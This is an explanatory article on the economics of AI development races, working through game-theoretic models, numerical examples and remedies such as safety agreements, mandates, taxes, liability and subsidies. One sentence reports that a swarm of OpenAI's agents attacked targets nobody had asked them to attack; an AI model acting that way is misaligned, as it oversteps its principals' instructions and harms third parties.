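# Safety agreements, liability, taxes, mandates and subsidies as remedies for unsafe AI races

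## How a race to build AI discourages precaution

In an AI race, several developers compete to be first with a powerful AI system, and hurrying raises the chance of a disaster. A developer that stops to test its system or secure it against theft bears the risk of being overtaken alone, but the extra care benefits everyone a disaster would hurt, including its rivals. Developers therefore tend to take less care than they would if they could all decide together, even when each of them understands the danger.

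Economists have modelled races between firms since the 1970s, at first to explain how companies compete for patents. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that those older models leave out the risk that the research itself causes a disaster for every competitor. When that risk is included, anyone who proposes a familiar remedy, such as a tax or a legal minimum of safety work, has to work out how it would affect the risk after rival firms adjust to it.

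### The parts of a race model

A race model is a mathematical game that consists of a list of players, the choices open to each, and a rule that turns everyone's choices into payoffs. The players are usually firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each player chooses its speed, meaning the effort it puts into advancing capabilities sooner. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms pick a number between zero (pausing) and one (racing flat out) at every moment. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three laboratories choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research. Precaution is any sacrifice that lowers the chance of disaster, including going slower. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce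 resources between speed and safety, so more of one means less of the other. Gan holds safety effort constant, so going slower is the only precaution available. A rule that raises safety spending without changing speed could therefore look quite different in these two models.

In the simplest models, the winner takes the whole prize. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and a firm's profit rises steadily with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability rises. Most of these models assume that a disaster wipes out every player's payoff, whoever caused it.

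*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why the threat of a shared disaster may not make firms cautious. If a catastrophe would harm a firm equally whether that firm or its rival launched the fatal system, the harm doesn't affect the firm's choice between going first and letting the rival go first, and only the prize does.

To predict what the players will do, modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, such that no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The players may not like the result. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a small game in which two developers each commit to being safe or unsafe throughout. If both are safe, they earn 59 units each. If both are unsafe, they earn 68 each. If only one is safe, it earns 5.4 and the unsafe one earns 121.6. An unsafe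 developer also loses everything with some probability p, which is a private risk, unlike the shared disaster above.

Suppose the risk p is 0.3. If its rival is safe, a developer gets about 85 on average by being unsafe and 59 by being safe. If its rival is unsafe, it gets about 48 by being unsafe and 5 by being safe. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, so both end up with about 48 when both could have had 59. Once p passes about 0.515, both being unsafe is still an equilibrium, but so is both being safe, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Above about 0.921, both being safe is the only equilibrium.

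### The first model of an AI race

The formal literature on AI races starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that later papers usually cite in its 2016 journal version. In its model, each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety, with probability s of success and 1 − s of disaster.

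A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival's victory. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets e = 0.4 to mean that a rival's win is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. At e = 1, a rival's win is just as bad as a disaster.

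Suppose two teams with full enmity and μ = 1 both start at complete safety, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 percent. Because it values a win one full unit more than a loss, this gives it an expected gain of 0.01. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds a 1 percent risk of disaster, for an expected loss of 0.005. The team gains overall, so it makes the cut, and the other team reasons the same way. Both keep reducing safety until winning is so risky that a further cut would bring no net gain. This happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if the formula exceeds 1. In this example, s is 0.5.

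So the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept full safety. Because both made the same cuts, neither team's chance of winning has changed.

The waste looks especially stark because the model assumes that the only drawback of safety for a team is falling behind in the race. Testing needs no budget, and an AI that arrives late is worth as much as one that arrives early. Complete safety is therefore the best outcome for the teams as a group. If precaution had other drawbacks, the best level would usually be below the maximum.

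### What makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases: teams know nobody's capability, each knows only its own, or all know everyone's. Setting μ = 1 in their formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
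| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity (e) reduces the danger in all three cases, because a team that minds losing less will risk less to avoid it.

More teams usually make matters worse. In the no-knowledge case, a team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness, but cutting safety still raises its odds of winning by the same amount. Extra teams lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, so that skill counts for much more than risk-taking. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formulas give a 3 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams cut safety in that setting, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms make matters worse for a different reason, which is that splitting a fixed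 pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool toward speed. Past a critical number, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance of capabilities is safest in their model. Without that information, no team can tell when it is in a close contest. When all capabilities are public, the runner-up can still win by cutting its safety to Δ below the leader's, where Δ is the leader's margin in capability. The leader makes that move unattractive by lowering its own safety to Δ/e, where e is enmity. With a margin of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader settles at a safety level of 0.2. To overtake, the runner-up would have to go down to 0.1, and winning at that level is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. The winner therefore takes more risk when the contest is closer.

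In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real developers were close to the ignorant case, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would solve it. That view is harder to defend now. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Developers who can say that much about their relative positions look more like the teams with public capabilities and a small Δ.

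This is not a general argument for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need. Their model is also static, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) observe in *Racing to Ruin*. Each team chooses only once, so no team can see a rival slow down and do the same in response. In models that allow such responses, information about rivals has better effects.

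### Five remedies and what each acts on

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might agree to leave the Nash equilibrium when the race is especially dangerous. In 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories began to describe their position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, described intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

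In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then called outright for slower growth in capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Voluntary pledges and a White House accord followed, though Gan notes that the accord sets no limit on speed. The proposals for maintaining a slower pace act on different parts of the race.

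A safety agreement is a promise among developers to take certain precautions or to stay below a certain pace. It limits developers' choices directly, with their consent. Rosario (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such an agreement in November 2026. Developers would commit to stay within common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

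A mandate also acts on the choice, by legally requiring a minimum of precaution, such as certain tests or a share of resources for safety. In the example with two teams and full enmity, a legal minimum of 0.8 would cut the chance of disaster from 50 to 20 percent, because both teams would choose exactly the minimum. Teams in that model can compete only by reducing precaution, but a real firm that has passed its tests can still hire more researchers and train its next system sooner. A speed cap, which limits how fast a firm may advance, is therefore a different instrument. Amodei's proposals for legislation, which Mynavi News set out in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), combine compulsory tests and audits with a speed cap, in the form of a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors.

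A corrective charge, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, makes a developer pay when it takes a risk, such as starting a dangerous training run. The amount should match the danger that the run creates for other people. The developer can still go ahead if the run is worth that much to it.

Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, even if it was careful. This goes further than the civil liability that Amodei wants to preserve, under which a company pays only for damage caused by its failure to take due care.

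A safety subsidy is public or private money that lowers a developer's cost of safety work. Firms have less reason to resist it than the other four remedies, but its effect depends on what developers give up to do that work. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the only thing a team gives up by taking precautions is ground in the race, so a subsidy would help only if it let the team reach the same level of safety with less delay.

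## What efficient precaution is, and why racing firms fall short of it

A remedy for an AI race can leave firms too reckless or slow them down too much, so comparing remedies requires a standard for how much precaution is enough. Complete safety can be that standard only in a model like that of Armstrong and colleagues, where the teams as a group lose nothing by being completely safe.

### How much precaution is enough

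Economists who study accidents have a standard definition of efficient precaution: the level of care that minimizes society's expected cost, which is the spending on care plus the average harm from accidents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) expresses this cost as x + p(x)h, where x is the spending on care, h is the harm an accident does, and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. At the efficient level, one more unit of care would cost society as much as the harm it prevents. Suppose the harm is 100 and one more safety test would lower the chance of an accident from 5 to 3 percent. The test prevents 2 units of harm on average, so it is worth doing if it costs less than 2.

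Shavell distinguishes the level of care from the level of activity. A driver takes care by driving at a moderate speed and sets the activity level by deciding how often to drive. In an AI race the two are hard to separate, because a developer's speed produces both the benefit and the danger. If the developer slows down, people lose whatever they would have gained by having the technology sooner.

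Efficient precaution differs from both the lowest possible risk and the firms' joint optimum. Aiming for the lowest possible risk ignores what precaution costs. It also doesn't always mean developing as slowly as possible. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that capabilities that have outpaced safety research stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. The firms' joint optimum is the level of precaution they would choose if they could decide together and bind themselves to the decision. It takes account of how each firm's speed affects its rivals, but leaves out everyone outside the industry.

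Much of the literature on AI races uses the joint optimum as its benchmark. Gan compares racing laboratories with a common rule that maximises their total payoff, and warns that this is not a social optimum because it leaves out consumers' gains and everybody else's losses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster matters only because it ends the firms' profits. They add that a slower pace would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses.

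### A race between two firms

The numerical example below illustrates the difference between these standards. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short and are not estimates for real companies.

Two firms choose speeds x₁ and x₂, and X is the total of the two. The expected payoff of firm i is

82·x_i/X + 9·ln X − x_i − X

The first term is the prize, worth 82, which each firm wins with probability equal to its share of total speed. The second term is revenue that each firm earns as the technology improves, whichever firm improves it. Because this revenue depends on the natural logarithm, ln, each extra unit of speed adds less than the one before. The third term is the firm's own development cost.

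The last term is each firm's expected loss from a disaster. The probability of disaster is 0.01X, so a total speed of 25 means a 25 percent chance. A disaster costs each firm 100, its whole worth, no matter which firm caused it, so the expected loss is 0.01X times 100, or X.

A disaster also costs people outside the two firms 200, which brings the total harm to 400. These people get some benefit from progress as well, worth 2·ln X. Society's payoff is therefore

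20·ln X − 5X

The 20 consists of 9 for each firm and 2 for everyone else. The 5 consists of 1 for development and 4 for expected harm. The prize is not counted because it only transfers money from one party to another, and hurrying does not make it bigger.

Each firm adds speed until one more unit brings in only as much as it costs that firm. When the two firms are equally fast, an extra unit brings a firm 41/X in expected prize money and 9/X in other revenue, where X is the firms' total speed. It costs the firm 1 in development and 1 in added danger to itself. The firms therefore stop adding speed when 50/X = 2, which makes total speed 25 and the chance of disaster 25 percent.

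Neither firm gains by slowing down alone. If one slows from 12.5 to 11.5, it loses 1.71 in expected prize money and 0.37 in other revenue but saves 2, so it ends up 0.08 worse off. It therefore doesn't slow down, even though its rival would gain 2.34 and people outside the industry would gain 1.92, together more than fifty times the firm's loss.

A firm would do even worse by dropping out. If it stopped while its rival went on at 12.5, it would still face a 12.5 percent chance of losing everything, and its payoff would fall from 32.5 to 10.2. Wioletta Dziuda gives much the same explanation for the finding that firms may race even when reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value. In the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's account (2026) of her model with Bueno de Mesquita and Polborn, she points out that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it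 is in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

### What society would choose, and what the firms would

One more unit of speed brings society a benefit of 20/X, where X is total speed, and costs it 5, made up of 1 in development costs and 4 in expected harm. The benefit equals the cost at a total speed of 4, which is the efficient level and carries a 4 percent chance of disaster. Slowing down from there would give up benefits at a rate of 5 per unit of speed, the same rate at which it would reduce development costs and expected harm combined, so this speed meets the definition of efficient precaution.

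Reducing the total speed to 1 would lower the chance of disaster to 1 percent, but society's payoff would be −5, compared with 7.7 at the efficient speed. That outcome is even slightly worse for society than a speed of 10. The logarithm also makes a complete halt infinitely bad, but this is a mathematical convenience and should not count as an argument against pausing AI.

If the two firms could decide together, they would count both firms' revenue and both firms' losses. One more unit of speed would bring them 18/X and cost them 3, so they would settle on a speed of 6. A binding rule that brought them down from 25 to 6 would give each firm 48.1, compared with 32.5 from racing. They would not want to go down to 4, because each would then get only 47.5. Self-interest may therefore explain much of a firm's request for regulation. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita makes this point in the Harris School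 of Public Policy account, saying that common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace with rivals.

The speed the firms would choose together, 6, is close to the efficient speed, 4, only because outsiders lose no more in the disaster than the two firms do. If outsiders lost 1,800 instead of 200, the efficient speed would drop to about 0.95. The firms would still race at 25, and would still choose 6 if they decided together, because their own payoffs would not change. When a disaster would harm people far beyond the industry, the speed the firms would agree on is therefore a poor guide to the efficient speed.

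### The hazard externality and the contest incentive

Two things push the firms' speed above the efficient level. The first is the hazard externality, the part of the danger that falls on others. Each unit of speed adds 4 to expected harm, of which the firm responsible bears 1, its rival bears 1, and people outside the industry bear 2. The second is the contest incentive, the gain from speed that comes only from taking the prize from the rival. In the race, this gain is the 41/X in expected prize money, all of which the rival loses.

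We can use a thought experiment to remove either one and leave the other in place. Suppose first that each firm bore all the harm its own speed caused. One more unit of speed would still bring 50/X, but it would cost 1 in development and 4 in harm, so total speed would be 10. Suppose instead that the firms bore only their own losses, as before, but the prize was awarded by a lottery with equal odds, so speed no longer improved a firm's chances. One more unit would bring 9/X and cost 2, and total speed would be 4.5.

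| Situation | Gain from one more unit of speed | Cost of one more unit | Total speed (also the % chance of disaster) | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms race | 50/X | 2 | 25 | −60.6 |
| Each firm bears all the harm from its own speed | 50/X | 5 | 10 | −3.9 |
| Firms' joint optimum | 18/X | 3 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Lottery for the prize | 9/X | 2 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| Efficient level | 20/X | 5 | 4 | 7.7 |

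How much of the excess speed is due to the contest depends on which cause we remove first. Starting from the race, the lottery lowers total speed by 20.5. If each firm already bears all the harm it causes, the lottery lowers total speed by only 8.2, from 10 to 1.8. Total speed is a ratio of gain to cost, and the lottery shrinks the gain while full responsibility raises the cost. Their effects therefore multiply, so there is no unique way to divide the excess speed between the two causes.

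The 1.8 is also less than the efficient 4, so correcting both problems completely would make the firms too slow. Each firm would then pay for all the harm it causes but receive only 9 of every 20 units of benefit from its speed. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) models a similar problem in ordinary research and development, with four distortions. Firms do too little research because they cannot capture all the value they create and because knowledge spills over to others. They do too much because a new product takes business from older ones and because researchers crowd into the same work. In the two-firm example, competition for the prize hides the firms' otherwise weak incentive to move quickly, which would show up if the prize stopped rewarding speed.

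The same shortfall explains why the firms' total speed under the lottery is below their joint optimum of 6. At a total speed of 4.5, one more unit from one firm would raise its rival's revenue by 2 and the rival's cost from danger by 1. The firm ignores both effects, although its rival would gain on balance if it went faster. The lottery's total speed is close to the efficient speed only because of the numbers used in this example.

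The two-firm example makes a simplification that matters when prizes are very large: it subtracts a fixed expected loss for the disaster from a firm's other payoffs. Doubling the prize raises total speed from 25 to 45.5 because the loss from a disaster stays at 100. Fudenberg and Koh, like Gan, weight payoffs by survival, multiplying a firm's future profits by the chance that no disaster has happened. Weighting the example's payoffs this way would restrain the increase in speed, because a disaster would also destroy the prize, so a firm with more to gain would have more to lose.

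### How much delay racing laboratories will accept

Gan separates the same two forces in a model that includes time. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each of three laboratories puts half its computing power into capability research and completes the period in 18 months.

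In this model, delay lowers danger because safety research continues, so laboratories know more about how to keep each later level of capability safe when they reach it. Delay also raises danger because laboratories spend more months with systems that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V. It is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or a probability of about 11 percent.

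Laboratories also lose something by waiting a month, so they will accept the delay only if V is high enough to make up for the loss. Gan calls this minimum value of V the hurdle. If a common rule slows all N laboratories together, the only loss is that everyone's rewards arrive a month later, so the hurdle equals the discount rate r.

A laboratory that considers slowing down alone faces a higher hurdle. It creates only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a month of delay on its part lowers the cumulative hazard by V/N. The other laboratories benefit from that reduction too, but it ignores their benefit. Its own rewards arrive later, which costs it r. It also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs κ(N−1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of what the whole industry is worth at the end, and κ measures how much a head start matters. The laboratory accepts the month if V/N is at least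 r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle:

Nr + κ(N−1)π

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, π at one half and κ at 0.075 per month. With that κ, a laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. The racing hurdle is then about 8.3 percent a month, made up of 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. This is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The racing hurdle rises with each additional competitor, from 5.0 percent with two laboratories to 10.6 percent with four. Because π cannot exceed one, the contest part cannot exceed 15 percent a month for three laboratories at this κ, however large the prize, whereas the two-firm example has no such ceiling.

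In the model, racing laboratories get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The best common rule lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6 percent by cutting capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power. The cut has to be this deep because installed computing power doubles every six months, so growth soon offsets a smaller cut. For example, halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the period only from 18 to 22.1 months. If the common rule may delay the end of the period by at most a year, it can lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47 percent.

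### How much of the risk comes from the contest

Gan also removes one force at a time. Removing the contest first, with the hazard externality still in place, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement a common rule would bring. If each laboratory first had to count all the hazard from its own research, the chance would fall from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest next would contribute only 39 percent of the total improvement.

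The order matters here for much the same reason as in the two-firm example. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every private gain from speed, including a better chance of winning, were three times as large. The contest therefore adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle when the hazard externality is present and 2.5 when it is absent.

Gan repeated the exercise for a less dangerous takeoff, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

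| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Research share when racing | 50% | 50% |
| Research share if speed did not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Research share if each laboratory counted all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Contest's share of the risk gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
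| Contest's share of the risk gap, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

On average, the contest is the larger cause when the danger is high, and the hazard externality is when the danger is lower. This seems to contradict *Racing to Ruin*, in which Fudenberg and Koh find that the competitive motive dominates when risk is low relative to profits. When risk is high, a firm in their model would rather stop if its rival stops too.

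The two results answer different questions. Fudenberg and Koh take the rewards of competition as given and ask what happens as the danger grows. Gan assumes that laboratories race at 50 percent in both columns and calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The required strength rises with the danger of the race.

### Assumed inputs and where the calibration fails

Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also takes from it a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, which the group gave for a regime where outside assessors limit each company's risk. The group offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed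 of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan applied the 40 percent to a more specific case, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, to work out how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

Gan assumed the discount rate and the prize's share, but calibrated the strength of the contest, κ, so that racing laboratories would put exactly half their computing power into research. Discounting and the hazard externality together account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 percent a month, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. If real laboratories hurry for other reasons, such as leaders thinking the danger is much smaller than 75 percent, this method counts those reasons as part of the contest too. The 91 percent is therefore better evidence that discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain such a fast race than that commercial rivalry explains nearly all of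 it.

No value of κ works for some inputs, such as a full-speed takeoff shorter than about 13 months. When the same total danger is packed into fewer months, each month spent with a dangerous system is riskier, so getting through quickly offers some protection. In a nine-month takeoff, a laboratory whose rivals put 50 percent into research would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as it can. The contest still matters in such cases. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and lets the laboratories choose, they race at the maximum of 95 percent, and removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap.

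The fit also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, and this failure matters more for the argument. Delay then prevents so little harm that discounting and the hazard externality alone push laboratories past 50 percent, so the contest is not needed to explain the result. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent, below that limit. Gan replies that the model assumes a full-speed takeoff, so its risk should be higher than estimates that allow for slower or safer paths. That is reasonable, but the case for blaming the contest then depends on a fairly pessimistic view of a full-speed takeoff.

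The fit also fails if the risk after a year's pause is still above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having powerful systems around rather than building new ones. In the extreme case, where safety research yields no knowledge, each extra month only adds exposure, so there would be no reason to slow the laboratories down, even through a common rule.

Gan also has each laboratory choose one research share and keep it for the whole takeoff period, so none can speed up to punish a rival that breaks a promise, or slow down because a rival has slowed down. A pledge to slow down must fail under these rules, since every laboratory gains by going back to a faster pace and the others cannot respond.

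## When rival developers keep a safety agreement without outside enforcement

Laboratories that can watch one another and change speed can threaten to start racing again if one of them breaks a promise to slow down, a threat that Gan's model rules out. When a firm would lose more from the resulting race than it would gain by cheating, the agreement is self-enforcing and needs no court or regulator.

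### The threat of renewed racing

Suppose the two firms in the numerical example face the same race in every period, with no known end, and agree to hold their total speed at 6, their joint optimum. Each firm follows a grim trigger strategy, which means it keeps its speed at 3 as long as the other firm does, but races in every later period once it sees a breach.

When both firms keep the agreement, each earns 48.1 per period. If one firm secretly breaks it, its best speed is about 10.6, which raises its chance of winning the prize from 50 to 78 percent. It earns 63.2 in that period, while its rival earns 25.0. From then on both race, and each earns 32.5 per period.

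The breach brings in about 15 once and costs nearly 16 in every later period. Whether it pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what a payoff in the next period is worth relative to the same payoff now. A firm keeps the agreement if

48.1/(1 − δ) ≥ 63.2 + 32.5·δ/(1 − δ)

and this holds when δ is at least 0.49. Firms that value the next period about half as much as the present one are patient enough.

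Slow detection makes the agreement harder to keep. If the rival needs four periods to notice a breach and respond, the cheating firm earns 63.2 in each of those periods before the race begins. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.49, so δ must be at least 0.84.

The threat also weakens if the race may end before anyone can carry it out. Suppose each period brings a 50 percent chance that one firm wins decisively and ends the race. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next period counts 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 times as much as the present one. That is below the 0.49 threshold, so each firm cheats. A known final period weakens the threat even more, because nobody can punish a breach in that period. Both firms will race then, so they have nothing to lose by racing in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

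| Firms | Periods before rivals respond | Chance of a decisive win per period | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 4 | 10% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 0.53 |

In the last two rows, every additional firm has the same payoff formula. Extra firms make cheating more tempting because each firm's share of the prize under the agreement is smaller, but they also make the race that follows a breach more damaging, and these effects nearly cancel. In practice, a larger group may have more trouble noticing a breach, which matters more in this example than the number of firms.

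Ordinary impatience is unlikely to break such an agreement. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, the two-firm agreement would survive a detection lag of more than 23 years. With an added 10 percent chance each month of a decisive win, it would survive a lag of only six months, so firms that expect someone to win soon have the most reason to cheat.

A firm may doubt that its rival would carry out a threat to race forever after a breach, because both would be better off forgiving each other. A milder threat can be enough, though. At a discount factor of 0.9, a firm loses more from two periods of racing than it gains from the breach. Patience does not guarantee an agreement, because if each firm expects the other to race in every period, racing is its best response at any discount factor.

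### Racing and pacing against a safety threshold

In the repeated example, both firms keep playing after a disaster, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, danger can build up over time and a disaster ends the game.

In their model, a firm's capability is the sum of all its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. The safety threshold is the highest capability AI can reach without danger, given the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, slower than a firm that races, and neither firm can change it. When the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard may rise with the gap between them.

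Before a disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Both firms therefore profit if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are tied race up to the safety threshold and then advance only as fast as it does. If they are tied above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, unless they are so far above it that they prefer to keep racing. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader decides how long to keep going before it waits.

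Neither profile involves punishment. Each firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold, not on past conduct, so neither firm can retaliate for a breach. An equilibrium in such strategies is called Markov perfect.

Suppose that racing raises a firm's own profit by 2 percent a year, a racing rival lowers it by 1 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent, and the safety threshold rises at half of racing speed. These rates have the same proportions as one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. Which profiles are equilibria then depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as it has under the true hazard, which may be rising.

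| Effective hazard | Racing an equilibrium? | Pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% a year | Yes | No |
| 0.5% to 1% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1% a year | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth that two firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. Here profits grow by 1 percent a year in a race and by 0.5 percent under pacing. If the hazard is below the difference, racing is more profitable for both. A firm that starts level and runs at full speed is never overtaken, so it can secure at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does. Below the cutoff, the firms therefore cannot sustain an agreement to pace forever.

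The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the extra growth a firm gets from its own racing when its rival races regardless. Above it, a firm with a lead would gain by slowing to the threshold's pace for a while, even though the follower keeps racing. Only the leader's capability creates danger, so the leader can make both firms safe by itself until the follower catches up.

Between the cutoffs, the firms need to trust each other. For example, at an effective hazard of 0.9 percent a year, pacing forever is worth 40 years of current profit to each of two level firms at the threshold, and racing forever is worth 34.5. If one firm is slightly ahead, still at the threshold, it could slow down until the other draws level. Slowing down is worth 37.0 years of the leader's current profit if the follower will then pace too, but only 34.0 if the follower will go on racing, which is less than the 34.5 from racing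 at once. The leader gives up the same lead in both cases, so its choice depends on what it expects the follower to do once they are level.

Firms can also reject a pause because safety would take too long to catch up. Suppose the hazard is a steady 0.9 percent a year whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Two level firms would accept a pause of up to about 12 years to let safety catch up. If it would take longer, they would keep racing, even under the pacing profile.

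Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress and a higher hazard both make pacing easier to sustain. Patience also helps if the hazard rises with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers late in a race. But if the hazard rises in proportion to distance, racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety progress moves the threshold almost as fast as a racing firm moves.

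The model's assumptions favor restraint more than they may appear to. The joint growth rate, α − β, must be below the discount rate, since otherwise an endless race without a disaster would have infinite value. A hazard as high as the discount rate is therefore always enough to make pacing an equilibrium. During a boom of a few years, profits may grow much faster than firms discount them, and the temptation to race could be considerably stronger than in the model.

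### What firms can achieve with threats

Firms that remember past conduct can use threats like the grim trigger. To see what such threats add, Fudenberg and Koh examine subgame-perfect equilibria. In these equilibria, a firm's strategy may depend on everything that has happened, but each firm must find it worthwhile to carry out its threats.

Threats do not help firms sustain permanent pacing. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms that start level at the threshold can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each prefers it to a permanent race. With the profit formula above, the same condition applies without threats. Unlike the condition in the two-firm example, it requires no minimum patience, because a rival here responds the instant a firm speeds up, leaving the cheating firm no time to gain in secret.

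Threats make other arrangements possible, such as taking turns to develop. If a firm's own progress raises its profit quickly enough compared with the discount rate and the hazard, taking turns is an equilibrium, and both firms earn more than they would by pacing. But it also takes them above the safety threshold. A successful agreement between firms can therefore be more dangerous than pacing, and the level they agree on may not suit anyone else.

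Low risk can rule out restraint. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level at the threshold race forever in the only subgame-perfect outcome. The yearly rates used above don't meet the discounting condition, because the discount rate plus the hazard would have to exceed 5 percent. At those rates, permanent pacing still fails when the hazard is low, but the theorem doesn't rule out more complicated arrangements.

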